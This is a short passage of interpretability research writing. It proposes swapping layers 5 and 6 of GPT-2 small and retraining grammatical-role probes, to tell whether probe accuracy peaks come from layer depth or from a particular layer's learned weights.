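The swapping experiments raise doubts about how much a layer's number means, because a model that predicts almost equally well with layers 5 and 6 swapped does not depend much on their order. A researcher could swap these layers in GPT-2 small and retrain the probes for grammatical roles. If probe accuracy still peaked at the fifth position, the peak would depend more on how many layers a vector has passed through than on what a particular layer had learned. If the peak moved to the sixth position with the original layer 5, that layer's weights would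 be the more likely cause.
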